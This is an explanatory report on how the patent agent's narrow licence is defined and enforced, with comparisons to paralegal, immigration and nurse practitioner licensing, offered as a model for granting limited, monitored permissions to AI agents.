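# Narrow Professional Licenses, Such as the Patent Agent's, as a Model for Limited Permissions for AI Agents

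## Licenses, patent practitioners and AI agents

A patent agent is a person without a law license whom the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allows to prepare clients' patent applications and argue for them before the office. Lawyers with the same registration are patent attorneys, and the two groups together are patent practitioners. A patent agent's registration does not allow the agent to draft a client's will or represent the client in a lawsuit. It is a narrow license, meaning permission to do only a defined part of a profession's work.

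The patent agent could also be a model for governing AI. AI systems can now carry out long stretches of professional work with little human help. A government could permit them to do certain tasks and keep the rest for people.

### Forbidden first, then permitted

A professional license permits a person to do work that the law otherwise prohibits. To get one, a person must meet certain conditions, usually some mix of education, an examination and a character check. Each license has a scope of practice, meaning the tasks, clients and settings it covers. Doing this work without the license is unauthorized practice, and doing it well is not a defense.

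Patent law enforces the ban against both unauthorized representatives and their clients. Kelleher, Harchick and Jaicks, in *Introduction to the Office of Enrollment and Discipline*, a set of slides from the staff who register and discipline patent practitioners, list unauthorized representatives among the people the office can pursue. Clients can lose their applications. According to the USPTO's *Mitigating fraud and misrepresentations in patent proceedings*, the agency has ended more than 3,800 applications for rule violations since fiscal year 2025 began, and one order in April 2026 ended more than 400 over unauthorized representation. The ban covers only acting for others, so many inventors may still represent themselves. Patent practitioners may also use unregistered assistants under supervision.

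A certificate attests to a skill but doesn't reserve any work for the people who hold it. A programmer can earn one from a software vendor, but programmers without one may lawfully do the same job. The USPTO's *Becoming a patent practitioner* tells successful candidates to expect a "certificate of registration", but this document is in effect a license, because with few exceptions only people who have one may do the work.

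The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a new drug or a high-risk medical device before the maker may sell it, and its product approval then covers every unit of the same design. Unlike an approved product, a licensed person has to admit mistakes and answer the regulator's letters.

A technical permission is a limit that software enforces on which data a person or program can reach and which actions it can take. A clerk whose login does not open the payroll files cannot read them, even if her contract allows it. A license relies instead on people obeying it and on someone punishing them when they don't. A person can therefore have the technical permission to do something but no legal right to do it, as happened in a disciplinary case that the USPTO uses in its training slides. Jie Yang was the patent practitioner of record in about 4,000 applications. A business associate got into her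 USPTO account, changed the password and had the notices sent to his own email address. The account let him file papers under her signature, though he was not registered and so had no license to represent anyone. Yang, who had not seen the filings or met the applicants, received a public reprimand and a year's probation, and the USPTO terminated about 3,100 applications.

### One invention, from draft to lawsuit

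A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States only the patent office grants patents, and it has a long queue. The USPTO (2026) counted about 475,233 new applications in fiscal year 2025 and 788,229 still awaiting examination at the end of it. For comparison, Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, put the number of utility patents issued that calendar year at about 325,800. (Utility patents protect how a thing works; design patents protect how it looks.)

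An individual who lives in the United States and applies in her own name may file a patent application without a patent practitioner, but few applicants do. Figures in the USPTO's *Required Use by Foreign Applicants and Patent Owners of a Patent Practitioner* (2026) show that practitioners represented about 98.7 percent of the 512,038 applications filed in fiscal year 2022. Many of those applicants were companies, which must use a practitioner. Since July 20, 2026, applicants who live abroad must also use one, and foreign applicants account for more than half of all filings.

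The engineer hires a patent agent. They first consider whether to apply, since a patent application normally becomes public and she might do better to keep the design secret under state law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets a patent agent weigh such alternatives as part of preparing an application. If she goes ahead, the patent agent drafts the specification, which describes the pump, and the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent will stop others from doing. Drafting the claims takes most of the skill, because the office will refuse claims that are too broad and a competitor can design around claims that are too narrow. BCG Attorney Search, a legal recruiting firm, estimates in its *2025 Patent Attorney Market Research Brief* that a typical utility application costs $8,000 to $15,000 to draft.

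The patent agent then signs and files the papers. An examiner at the patent office takes up the case about 20 months later, according to BCG Attorney Search. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications and usually writes back with objections. The patent agent answers in writing by narrowing a claim or arguing that the examiner has misunderstood an earlier pump, and may ask for an interview. If the examiner still objects, the patent agent can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office. A patent agent may handle all of this work, from preparing the application to arguing for it, which is called patent prosecution and is unrelated to criminal law.

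The patent agent's permission covers little outside the patent office. If the board also rejects the engineer's application and she wants to go to federal court, she needs a lawyer to represent her there. She also needs a lawyer for her brand name, because a patent agent's registration covers only patent matters, even though the same agency handles trademarks.

Say instead that the patent issues and a manufacturer offers to buy it. Ownership passes by a written assignment, and here the line gets fine. The federal rule allows a patent agent to draft an assignment in connection with a matter before the office, on condition that the document does no more than repeat an obligation the parties already have. Advising the engineer on what the sale contract should promise, or writing new terms into it, is ordinary legal work under state law, and for that she needs a lawyer. (The general test behind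 this line asks whether a service is reasonably necessary to work before the office.)

A year later the manufacturer, now the owner, finds a rival selling a copy and sues for infringement in a federal district court. A patent agent cannot represent it there. Its lawyer must be admitted to that court but need not be registered with the patent office, so a trial lawyer who could not lawfully have drafted the application for a client may defend the resulting patent before a jury. The rival may ask the office to cancel the patent, and a patent agent can appear in that proceeding. A patent agent's scope of practice therefore depends on the forum and the task and has little to do with difficulty, since drafting good claims for a complicated machine may well be harder than drafting a simple bill of sale.

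### Two credentials, one registration

Patent agents and patent attorneys must meet the same requirements: a scientific or technical background, a pass on the patent office's examination on its own rules and procedures, and good character. The office's scheduled fees total $791 for a candidate who passes the first time. At the end of the process, the office registers a candidate as a patent agent unless they are a lawyer and file a recent certificate of good standing from the highest court of a state, in which case it registers them as a patent attorney.

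| | Patent agent | Patent attorney |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific or technical background | Required | Required |
| Patent office examination | Required | Required, the same one |
| State law license | None | Required |
| Patent prosecution | Yes | Yes |
| Trademark work before the office | No | Yes |
| Contracts and court cases | No, apart from some assignments | Yes, where the state or court admits them |
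| Active practitioners | 13,906 (May 2025) | Roughly 38,700 (estimate) |

The number of patent agents comes from Vault, a careers site, which credits the patent office. The number of patent attorneys is the remainder after subtracting those agents from BCG Attorney Search's count of about 52,596 active patent practitioners of both kinds. BCG also credits the office but does not date its count, so the remainder is only a rough guide. The office's own breakdown is older. The USPTO's *List/Roster of Active Patent Attorneys and Agents* had 10,830 patent agents and 32,391 patent attorneys in March 2015, and the USPTO's *Changes to Representation of Others* (2003) reported nearly 28,000 registered people, about 80 percent of them lawyers. On these figures, the share of patent agents has risen from about a fifth to about a quarter.

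Patent agents' share of practitioners may rise further. *The Patent Workforce Is Attracting Fewer Attys, More Agents* (Schliep, 2025) describes a long decline in the number of lawyers taking the examination. Harrity & Harrity, a patent law firm that helped prepare the data, notes that patent agents have outnumbered patent attorneys among new entrants since 2020. The yearly intake is small. It fell to 613 in 2022 and recovered to 1,003 in 2024, and the USPTO's current planning figure, given in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), is 1,094 registrations a year.

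The office also offers an even narrower license. Since January 2024, people with degrees in fields such as industrial design or fine art have been able to register to handle only design patents, after passing the same examination as everybody else. Bloomberg Law's *Design Patent Bar Plagued by Low Applicant Numbers Two Years In* (2026) reports that only 47 people had applied by February 2026 and that the register held five, all of them patent agents.

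Registering patent practitioners gives the USPTO better paperwork and somebody to question. When an inventor acting alone files a false statement and then abandons the application, the office in effect loses its means of finding out what happened. A practitioner has a duty to cooperate with investigations even after the application ends. The USPTO gave this as one of its reasons for requiring foreign applicants to use a practitioner. Practitioners also have a stake in answering the office's letters whether or not any particular patent issues.

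### AI agents and the proposal

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. An ordinary chatbot answers a question about patent claims with text, but an agent with the right tools could search earlier patents, draft claims for the quieter pump, check them against the drawings, fill in the forms and, if it had access to an account, file them. Patent firms already use AI for parts of this work. John Harrity, a co-founder of Harrity & Harrity, has said that AI significantly reduces the time his firm needs to prepare an application.

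Every AI agent has a developer and an operator, though one company can be both. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, the software that produces the agent's text and decisions. The operator is the company or person that puts the agent to work and offers its service, such as a law firm that builds a drafting service on another company's model. An instance is one running copy of the agent. The law firm might have 300 instances running one morning, each working on a different client's application, and none by midnight. The developer may replace the model the following week while the service keeps its name.

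The proposal is to license AI agents for professional work roughly as the patent office registers patent agents. Reserved work would stay closed to AI agents by default. An AI agent that passed suitable tests could receive a narrow license specifying which tasks it may do, for which clients and in which settings. The license would also set an autonomy level, meaning how far the AI agent may act without a human approving each case. A regulator would monitor the AI agent's record and could widen, narrow or withdraw the license. With such a license, an AI agent might draft and file the engineer's application and answer the examiner, then hand over to a lawyer when the manufacturer made its offer.

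Any similar license for AI agents has to deal with personal accountability and identity. A patent agent is personally accountable for her work and can lose her reputation and livelihood over it, which is not true of an AI agent. She is also the same person when she takes the examination and when she faces a complaint ten years later. For an AI agent, it is not obvious whether the model, the operator's service or the single instance that did the work would hold the license.

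## How the law bounds a patent agent's work

One paragraph of federal regulation, 37 CFR 11.5(b)(1), sets out what a patent agent may do. (Title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or CFR, covers patents and trademarks.) Congress gave the patent office the power to write this regulation. Courts have since worked out how far it overrides state law and how much it protects clients.

### The rule, task by task

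The current text, printed in the Federal Register (2023), opens with a list of tasks. A patent agent may prepare and prosecute any patent application, which includes drafting the specification and claims, answering the examiner and arguing in writing that the invention deserves a patent. Advising a client who is considering filing also counts as practice before the office, even if the client decides not to file. The agent may also prepare papers for other proceedings there, such as appeals to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and reexaminations, in which the office looks again at a patent it has already granted. The list is open-ended, since practice "includes, but is not limited to" these tasks.

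After the list, the rule gives a general test, under which registration covers services that are "reasonably necessary and incident to" preparing and prosecuting applications, or to other patent proceedings at the office in which the practitioner may take part. Its two examples are considering whether the client would do better with some form of protection under state law, and drafting certain assignments. Either would be ordinary legal work in another setting, but a patent agent may do them because they serve a patent application or proceeding.

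Under the same test, work that looks clerical can count as legal work. While the USPTO was revising the rule in 2008, one commenter wanted patent practitioners to be free to work with unsupervised "invention promoters", companies that sell inventors help with their ideas. The office refused. It said that handing over a list of earlier patents found in a search is not a legal service, but that passing on information for a practitioner to use in describing the invention is. Only the second task therefore needs a patent practitioner's supervision.

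The USPTO had more trouble with assignments, which transfer ownership of a patent application. Patently-O (2007), a patent law blog, reported a proposal under which registration would not have allowed patent agents to prepare assignments or even choose a standard form. Practitioners objected that a patent agent could then advise on state law but could not prepare the transfer of an application she had just written. An application with inventors in several states might need a lawyer in each. The USPTO partly gave way, reasoning that assignments are tied to prosecution because a recorded assignment lets the new owner of the whole invention control the application and exclude the previous owner.

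The permission still covers only documents that repeat the terms of an existing obligation, which may be oral. The sentence that sets the conditions is badly drafted, and readers disagree about when it applies. Patently-O's *PTO Revises Rules of Ethics and Professionalism* (2008) interpreted it to cover assignments made while the patent agent is filing or prosecuting the application. A federal judge later interpreted it to cover only assignments made before filing.

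### Sperry v. Florida

States normally decide who may practice law, and at least one, Florida, tried to stop patent agents from practicing there. That dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sperry v. Florida ex rel. Florida Bar* (1963).

Sperry worked from an office in Tampa. He was on the patent office's register but had no law license from any state. He advised Florida clients on whether they could patent their inventions, and he drafted and filed their applications. He also called himself a "patent attorney", a title that the patent office had used for lawyers and nonlawyers alike until 1938. The Florida Bar sued him for unauthorized practice. Sperry admitted the facts and replied that he did only work that went to the patent office. Until he joined the state bar, Florida's highest court barred him from using the title, giving legal opinions, drafting legal documents, preparing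 patent applications, advertising that he could prepare them, and practicing law in any other way. Sperry challenged only the parts of the order that covered work under his federal registration.

Chief Justice Earl Warren conceded in his opinion that preparing a patent application for somebody else is the practice of law, and that Florida could have kept nonlawyers out of it if Congress had not acted. But Congress had authorized the commissioner of patents to recognize "agents, attorneys, or other persons", and the commissioner had opened a register for nonlawyers. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, so a state could not require a second license for work that a federal license already permitted. If it did, its licensing board would be reviewing the federal decision that the person was qualified.

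The justices also rejected Florida's fallback argument that federal registration carried an unstated condition that the work comply with state law. Such a condition would have left patent agents free to practice only in the District of Columbia, where the patent office then was. The office's trademark regulations did contain this condition, which suggested that its absence from the patent regulations was deliberate. The office had proposed adding it in 1948 but dropped the idea after a lawyer objected that the states would end up deciding what registered practitioners could do. Inventors had also been able to deal with the office by mail since 1836, so nobody had expected practitioners to gather in Washington.

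Another argument against Florida's reading was that it would have threatened nearly half the profession. Of the 7,544 people on the register in November 1962, 1,801 were not lawyers and another 1,687 were lawyers without a license in the state where they worked. In Florida, 62 of the 73 patent practitioners did not belong to the state bar.

The U.S. Supreme Court also considered whether clients would be safe. It blamed patent agents in particular for the deceptive advertising that plagued inventors in the nineteenth century. The patent office responded by requiring registration in 1899 and approving practitioners' advertisements from 1918, and it later added a demanding examination. By the 1950s, it told a federal commission that it saw "no significant difference" between lawyers and nonlawyers in ability or ethics. This was the office's view of its own register, and the Court cited no data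 for it. Still, Florida said it wanted to protect people from unskilled and dishonest practitioners, and by 1963 a federal agency was providing that protection.

Under the ruling, registration permits only services that are reasonably necessary and incident to preparing and prosecuting patent applications, and the states keep control of all other legal work. The justices did not specify these services, partly because the commissioner had issued no regulation on the point. They noted, however, that a patent agent must be able to give opinions on whether an invention is patentable, since she can hardly prepare an application without judging that. She may also advertise her specialty if she does not misrepresent the scope of her license. The patent office later based section 11.5(b)(1) of its rules on the Court's phrase "reasonably necessary and incident to."

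A federal license for AI agents could cause the same conflict with the states. Sperry won because Congress had passed a statute and the agency had acted under it. An agency that licensed AI agents without clear authority from Congress would therefore have a much weaker case.

### Confidential, but only within the scope

In American courts, attorney-client privilege usually lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with her lawyer. For decades, trial courts disagreed about whether clients of patent agents had a similar privilege. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, answered the question in *In re Queen's University at Kingston* (2016).

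Queen's University owned patents on devices that respond to a user's attention, for example by pausing a video when the user looks away. In 2014 it sued Samsung in Texas over a phone feature called SmartPause. Samsung demanded the university's correspondence with the patent agents who had handled its patent applications. The trial court ordered the university to produce it, and the university asked the Federal Circuit to block the order before the documents became public.

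The judges recognized a new patent-agent privilege by two votes to one. Judge Kathleen O'Malley, relying heavily on *Sperry*, reasoned that if patent prosecution is the practice of law, and Congress wanted clients to be able to choose between a patent agent and a patent attorney, then a client who chooses the agent should not lose confidentiality. She also noted that many clients had been copying a lawyer into every message to be safe, which independent inventors often could not afford to do.

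The privilege extends exactly as far as the patent agent's authority, which O'Malley defined using 11.5(b)(1). It does not protect opinions on whether a product infringes a patent, or opinions on the validity of someone else's patent when the client wants them for a lawsuit or for buying or selling the patent. The court added in a footnote that giving such opinions would probably also be unauthorized practice. The client has to show that each communication falls within the agent's authority, so an agent who exceeds it can expose the client's secrets and put her own registration at risk.

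Judge Jimmie Reyna dissented. He argued that courts should be slow to create privileges because each one allows evidence to be withheld, and that patent agents had managed without this one for over a century. Many worked under lawyers, whose privilege already covered them. He also noted that the commissioner of patents had told Congress at a 1928 hearing that a patent agent's client would not be able to claim privilege in court. O'Malley replied that the commissioner had no say over courtroom privileges and could not have foreseen how heavily later lawsuits would depend on the history of an application.

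Reyna's complaint about the boundary itself is harder to answer. The rule's list is open-ended, and some items depend on what the client intends or on state law, so a client might have to hire a lawyer just to find out whether her conversations with her patent agent were privileged. The majority offered no solution and sent the case back to Texas for the trial court to consider individual claims of privilege. The boundary had worked tolerably well as a guide for practitioners, but opposing lawyers would now also apply it to old emails to test whether they were privileged.

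### Three documents near the line

The engineer with the quieter pump might ask her patent agent for an opinion on whether a competitor's older patent on a similar pump is valid. The agent would compare the patent's claims with still earlier pumps, much as she does when judging whether a client's own invention is new. Whether the agent may give the opinion depends on why the engineer wants it. According to Patently-O, the office's comments on the 2008 rule prohibit the opinion if the client is contemplating litigation "and not seeking reexamination". The same opinion is permitted if the engineer plans to ask the office to reexamine the competitor's patent.

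A client can want a validity opinion for both a lawsuit and a patent office review. Samsung, for example, asked the office to review Queen's University's patents while the university was suing it. The office's wording suggests that a patent agent could write a validity opinion for a client in that position. But the Federal Circuit left out the words about reexamination when it listed what the privilege does not cover, so an agent might lawfully write the opinion and the other side might still be able to obtain it in court. The office could think of no circumstance in which an infringement opinion would be part of practice before it, so if the engineer asks whether her own pump would infringe the older patent, she needs a lawyer.

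If a manufacturer offers the engineer a royalty for permission to make her pump, the contract is a patent license, and she remains the owner. The office's reason for allowing assignments does not apply to a license, which does not change who controls the application, and 11.5(b)(1) does not mention licenses. The office's long-standing position, which Reyna quoted, is that a patent agent cannot draw up a license if the state where the agent lives treats drafting contracts as practicing law. Federal registration does not change this, so two patent agents with identical registrations might get different answers in different states. A cautious agent would send the engineer to a lawyer.

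A patent agent may draft an assignment that copies the terms of an existing obligation, whether written or oral. Suppose that before she met the patent agent, the engineer signed an agreement to transfer her rights in the pump to a company she was starting with a friend. The patent agent may put those terms into an assignment and have her sign it. If the friend now wants the company to own her future improvements as well, that is a new term, and the patent agent may not add it. If the founders' agreement was only oral, somebody must first decide what they agreed to, which may take as much legal judgment as writing a new contract.

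The type of document is not enough to sort these cases. A supervisor would have to know what the client meant to do with the opinion, or what the parties had already promised each other, and neither is easy to write into software.

### Narrower still: design patents, and the trademark exception

The patent office's rule for design patent agents, whom it began registering in January 2024, repeats its general rule almost word for word, with "design" added. These agents therefore do the same kinds of tasks as other patent agents, but only for design patents. Supporters pointed out that the office already hired design examiners from the degree programs that the new registration accepts.

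Much of the new regulation is about labeling. A design patent practitioner must write "design" next to her signature, and she may use a title such as "design patent agent". One commenter also wanted a letter next to her registration number. According to the Federal Register, the office's filing system could not handle letters, so she gets a number from a separate series instead. The office also restricted group appointments. A group of practitioners can share one "customer number", which a client uses to appoint all of them at once. If any member is a design patent practitioner, the client cannot use that number for a utility application.

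Three commenters opposed the whole idea, partly because someone who can only obtain design patents has a reason to recommend them. A client with a new pump might need a design patent on how it looks, a utility patent on how it works, or both. The office answered that every practitioner owes clients competent representation, which includes telling them what the practitioner is not allowed to do. That answer is weak because the rule expressly lets design patent practitioners weigh alternatives under state law but does not mention utility patents, which are federal. The opponents' worry applies to any narrow license, because clients often ask the license holder first whether they need something else.

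According to the USPTO's *OG Notices* (2004), any lawyer in good standing with a state's highest court may handle trademark matters before the office, but a patent agent may not, even after passing the office's own examination. Trademark applicants who live abroad must hire a licensed lawyer.

In a public comment to the office, Abhyanker pointed out that patent agents' work also often requires complex legal analysis, and cited *Sperry* to argue that the office could admit nonlawyers to trademark work in the same way. The opinion supports this argument to some extent. The statute at issue covered people with any business before the office, and the trademark regulations at the time deferred to state law because the office had written them that way.

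### Patent agents who stray

*OED Warns Patent Agents*, an article on a legal ethics site about the patent office's disciplinary staff, singles out trademark services as a problem area for patent agents. It warns that an agent can lose her registration over them.

Bang-er Shia was a patent agent who acted for years as a domestic representative, a contact in the United States for trademark applicants abroad. She went well beyond that role, improperly signing trademark documents and filing papers that foreign lawyers had prepared. She carried on after the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) barred her from acting as a representative. An administrative law judge found that she had violated six ethics rules and excluded her from patent, trademark and all other practice before the office, according to the USPTO's *In the Matter of Bang-er Shia* (2016). The head of the office upheld the decision.

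Shia thus lost her right to do patent work because of what she had done with trademarks. A license holder who can lose the whole license for exceeding its scope has a strong reason to stay well within it. But her case involved much more than a mistake about scope, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to a patent agent who honestly misjudged one contract.

The person accused of unauthorized patent practice in the USPTO's *In the Matter of Kley Achterhof* (2019) was not on the register. If someone is suspected of unauthorized practice in legal work unrelated to the office, its discipline director may, but does not have to, refer the matter to the authorities in the appropriate state, according to the federal regulations as republished on the site CustomsMobile.

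Enforcement probably works best where the office can see the work. Shia's trademark papers went to the same agency that had registered her as a patent agent. A license contract or a validity opinion goes to the client, and the office may never learn of it without a complaint or a lawsuit.

### Why the boundary holds, and where else it might

Most of what a patent agent produces goes to the patent office, which can check her name against its register and refuse her papers. The limits on her work are clear for the applications and replies to examiners that the office receives, but less clear for opinions and contracts, which are usually not filed there. The office also writes the rules she works under and tests her on them, and since *Sperry* those rules have authorized the same patent work in every state.

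Clients can also check the register themselves on the USPTO's website, where practitioners can indicate whether they are taking new clients. When a client needs something outside the agent's license, she can take the whole file to a patent attorney. But as Reyna pointed out, a client who used a patent agent must hire a second person if she wants to appeal the office's refusal to the Federal Circuit, whereas a patent attorney could handle the appeal too.

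Work before other government agencies comes closest to this arrangement. When Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, it left each federal agency to decide whether to admit nonlawyers, and the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned some 40 agencies that had faced the question. State courts had by then considered nonlawyers handling tax, immigration, labor and freight-rate cases. Of these fields, tax may be the closest match. A return goes to one federal agency, and in 1998 Congress created a limited privilege for nonlawyers authorized to practice before the Internal Revenue Service. But some tax work resembles a validity opinion, since advice on how to arrange a sale may stay in a client's files for years before any official reads it.

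No agency like the patent office reviews a will when it is made. State law governs what the will must contain, but the client signs it and keeps it, and a mistake may come to light only after she has died. Doctors have public registers and can refer patients to specialists, but no agency checks each diagnosis to see whether the person who made it was allowed to. Someone also has to examine a patient's symptoms before anybody knows whose scope of practice they fall under. A regulator that wanted to try narrow licenses for AI agents would find it easier to start with patent applications, tax returns or customs declarations than with wills or medical advice.

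## What happened when other professions created narrow licenses

Patent agents have practiced for more than a century, but newer narrow licenses have been less successful. Washington State created one for family law in 2012 and voted to close it in 2020. Utah's has attracted few people, and Arizona's is growing slowly. A federal program that lets nonlawyers represent immigrants is over 60 years old, yet by April 2026 it had no permanent staff left to approve applications. There are few good evaluations of these programs. The best evidence on quality comes from medicine, where economists have compared nurse practitioners with physicians.

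### Paralegal licenses in three states

Paralegals normally do legal work under a lawyer's supervision. Washington, Utah and Arizona each created a license that lets paralegals take on their own clients. *The Surprising Success of Washington State's Limited License Legal Technician Program*, by Solomon and Smith, gives the fullest account of Washington's license. *Allied Legal Professionals*, by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, compares the state programs.

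| | Washington: limited license legal technician | Utah: licensed paralegal practitioner | Arizona: legal paraprofessional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First licenses | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 |
| Fields | Family law | Family law, debt collection, landlord and tenant | Family, minor criminal, smaller civil, administrative, juvenile and probate cases |
| In court | May advise the client and answer the judge's questions | Limited help | Full representation |
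| Practical training | 3,000 hours, later 1,500 | 1,500 hours | 120 hours, plus a year of legal work for people without a law-related degree |
| License holders | 70 active (end of 2025) | 23 active (2022) | 79 licenses issued (2021 to 2024) |

Washington intended its license for people who earned too much to get free legal aid but could not afford a lawyer. A technician could prepare a client's divorce papers, explain the procedure and give legal advice within the license's scope. In 2019 the state's supreme court voted five to four to let technicians negotiate with the other side and sit beside their clients at hearings. Besides the supervised hours, candidates needed an associate degree, 45 credits of paralegal courses and 15 credits of family law, and they had to pass three exams. Until the end of 2016, paralegals with ten years' experience could skip much of this, and most of the first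 candidates did.

Solomon and Smith interviewed more than twenty people involved in the program, including judges, clients and technicians. One client, a schoolteacher, had left her lawyer after his bill passed $20,000 with no trial in sight. A technician then handled her filings, trial preparation and letters to the other side for about $4,000. A judge estimated that a technician's help could shorten a trial by about a third, because he no longer had to explain to the parties what information he needed. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from people who agreed to talk about the program, and there is no comparison group. The National Center for State Courts was partway through a full evaluation when the court voted in June 2020 to close the program, and the evaluation stopped too.

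In its letter announcing the decision, the Washington Supreme Court (2020) cited the program's cost and the small number of people interested in it. The program had cost $1.3 million over seven years and had 46 active technicians, or about $28,000 for each. Solomon and Smith reply that the program cost each of the state's lawyers, whose fees paid for it, only $7 a year, and that more than 200 students were working toward the license. They attribute the closure to politics. The state bar both regulates lawyers and promotes their interests, and a vocal group of members feared losing business. Two justices who had voted for the wider scope retired, and their replacements, who faced elections that November, voted to close the program.

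Both explanations may be right. The lawyers were hostile to the program, but even the board that ran it did not expect it to cover its costs before 2029. In making that forecast, the board also assumed that the court would add two fields of law and halve the required experience.

Students already in training had until July 31, 2023 to finish, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Decision to Sunset LLLT Program*, so the number of technicians kept rising after the vote. Complaints also rose. Solomon and Smith counted only two in the first seven years, both of which the bar dismissed. The *WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* (2026) lists 16 grievances against the 70 technicians in 2025 alone, and one suspension. The state's 704 limited practice officers, who prepare documents for property sales, received four grievances. The technicians' rate was much higher, but a grievance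 is only an accusation. Family lawyers would be a fairer comparison, because people are more likely to be angry after a divorce than after a house purchase.

Utah began with four licensed paralegal practitioners in 2019, and four more applicants expected to take their examinations the following March, according to Above the Law's *Utah's Licensed Paralegal Practitioner Program Starts Small* (2019). The Utah State Bar counted 23 practitioners in its *2021–22 Annual Report* (2022), up from 13 a year earlier. A committee of the Utah Supreme Court (2026) has since surveyed judges, paralegals and law firms to find out why growth has been "stagnant".

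One reason is that the easiest route to the license, a temporary rule for paralegals with seven years' experience, has closed. Almost all the first practitioners qualified that way. Another reason is money. According to minutes published by the Utah Supreme Court (2025), a practitioner on the committee said she had to charge more than $200 an hour to match what firms bill for an ordinary paralegal. She had no low-income clients. Another practitioner told the committee that people in housing and debt cases often cannot pay anyone. In the most recent round of examinations, nobody took the debt collection paper and one person took the landlord and tenant paper. The license has therefore had the least effect in the fields where Utah's officials see the greatest demand.

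Utah's limits on the scope of practice also caused trouble. Practitioners must use court-approved forms or write documents consistent with them, a rule that was supposed to reassure lawyers and make the limits clear. But the state shut down the online system that supplied the forms, and the bar could not afford to maintain a replacement. Family cases also need more tailoring than a standard form allows. Opponents in court have argued that a practitioner who altered a form went beyond her license, and her client has to pay for that argument. Minutes from the Utah Supreme Court (2026) record that the committee's paralegal group agreed in April 2026 to recommend dropping the forms rule. The group also wants to confine new practitioners to family law and let them do more there. Regulators of AI agents may be tempted to permit only approved forms because such a rule would be easy to enforce in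 software.

Of the 26 Utah judges and court commissioners who answered the committee's survey, 7 percent called the practitioners "very useful", 46 percent "somewhat useful" and 11 percent "not useful at all". About a third had never encountered one in court. This is weak evidence either way, and the license's administrator told the committee that there was too little data for a proper evaluation.

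Arizona lets its legal paraprofessionals do much more. They can take a case from the first filing through trial without a lawyer's supervision, though they need a separate license for each field. The state's rules list what they may not do, such as dividing a business in a divorce or staying on a case after an appeal. The state issued 10 licenses in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 25 in each of the next two years, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Assessing Arizona's Legal Paraprofessionals*.

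In *Outcomes of Nonlawyer Legal Practitioner Models*, Marsh takes the Arizona court's 2024 survey as evidence of satisfied clients, low costs and few complaints, and concludes that other states could copy Arizona's program. But only about 32 clients and 38 lawyers answered. Satisfied clients also may not know whether a lawyer would have gotten them a better result, so the survey can't show whether a nonlawyer's work is as good as a lawyer's.

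### Immigration representatives and the organizations behind them

The US Justice Department accredits nonlawyers to represent immigrants, but unlike the states, it does so only through an organization. A charity that wants one of its caseworkers to help people apply for citizenship must first apply for recognition, which is open only to nonprofit, tax-exempt organizations. It must show that it has access to enough knowledge and experience of immigration law. If it charges fees, it also needs a written policy for clients who cannot pay. The charity then asks the department to accredit the caseworker, who must have her own knowledge and experience of immigration law.

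Accreditation comes in two grades. With partial accreditation, a caseworker can represent clients before US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides applications for citizenship and other benefits. The Department of Justice's *Recognition and Accreditation Program Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the public roster marks her "DHS only", for the Department of Homeland Security. With full accreditation, she can also represent people in immigration court, where the government may be trying to deport them. *Expanding Immigration Capacity* (2026), a presentation by the Massachusetts immigrant advocacy group MIRA Coalition, notes that most representatives have only partial accreditation and that those with full accreditation are highly experienced.

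The two grades are defined by where the representative may practice, much as a patent agent's scope is. The charity's outside lawyer has time to check a draft of a written application, but at a hearing the representative has to respond on the spot.

The caseworker may offer these services only through a recognized organization, so she cannot quit and open her own office. The charity has to keep records and report to the department. Rules that the department published in the Federal Register (2016) provide for sanctions against both organizations and representatives. The caseworker answers for her own conduct, and the charity can lose its recognition, so each has a reason to watch the other. A wronged client can also complain about the charity, which will probably still be there after the caseworker has moved on. Of the human schemes, this one is the closest to an AI agent working for an operator.

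Utah is now working through the same problem with its community justice advocates, people such as social workers who give free legal help alongside their ordinary jobs. The committee wants advocates to keep their license when they change jobs, but it has not decided what should happen when an advocate leaves the organization that handled her training, supervision and complaints.

The federal program also depends on a small office. ILRC (2026), an immigrant legal resource center that campaigns for the program, reports that the department used to decide applications within 90 days. In 2025 decisions took six to eight months, and then the department reassigned all the program's permanent full-time staff. In April 2026 more than 330 nonprofits protested that the department had approved no applications since the reassignment, according to the National Partnership for New Americans (2026). Renewals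 also stalled, so representatives could lose their accreditation without having done anything wrong. The American College of Trial Lawyers (2026) defended the program that May, although its members might have been expected to resent nonlawyers in court.

There appears to be no national evaluation of the representatives' work and no published complaint rate. The main evidence in the program's favor is that it lasted six decades and that trial lawyers want to keep it.

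### Nurse practitioners in the emergency room

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The United States has about one nurse practitioner for every three physicians. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, let nurse practitioners practice without a physician's supervision. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) used this change to compare the two professions across 1.1 million emergency department visits.

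Emergency departments tend to give nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so a simple comparison would have misled Chan and Chen. They instead compared patients who came to the same department in the same month, on the same day of the week and at the same hour, but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. A patient who arrived when more of them were working was more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how sick the patient was. The method assumes that patients do not choose when to arrive according to who is working. Chan and Chen supported this assumption by showing that patients' characteristics hardly varied with the number of nurse practitioners on duty.

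Chan and Chen found that patients stayed 11 percent longer when a nurse practitioner treated them, and their emergency care cost 7 percent more. Preventable hospitalizations, which better earlier care might have avoided, were 20 percent more common over the following 30 days. They found no statistically significant difference in deaths. Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often, as a careful person would when less sure of the diagnosis.

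The simple comparison had suggested the opposite, that nurse practitioners used fewer resources and had fewer preventable hospitalizations. Anyone who compares licensed AI agents with human professionals will face the same problem if the AI agents get the easier cases.

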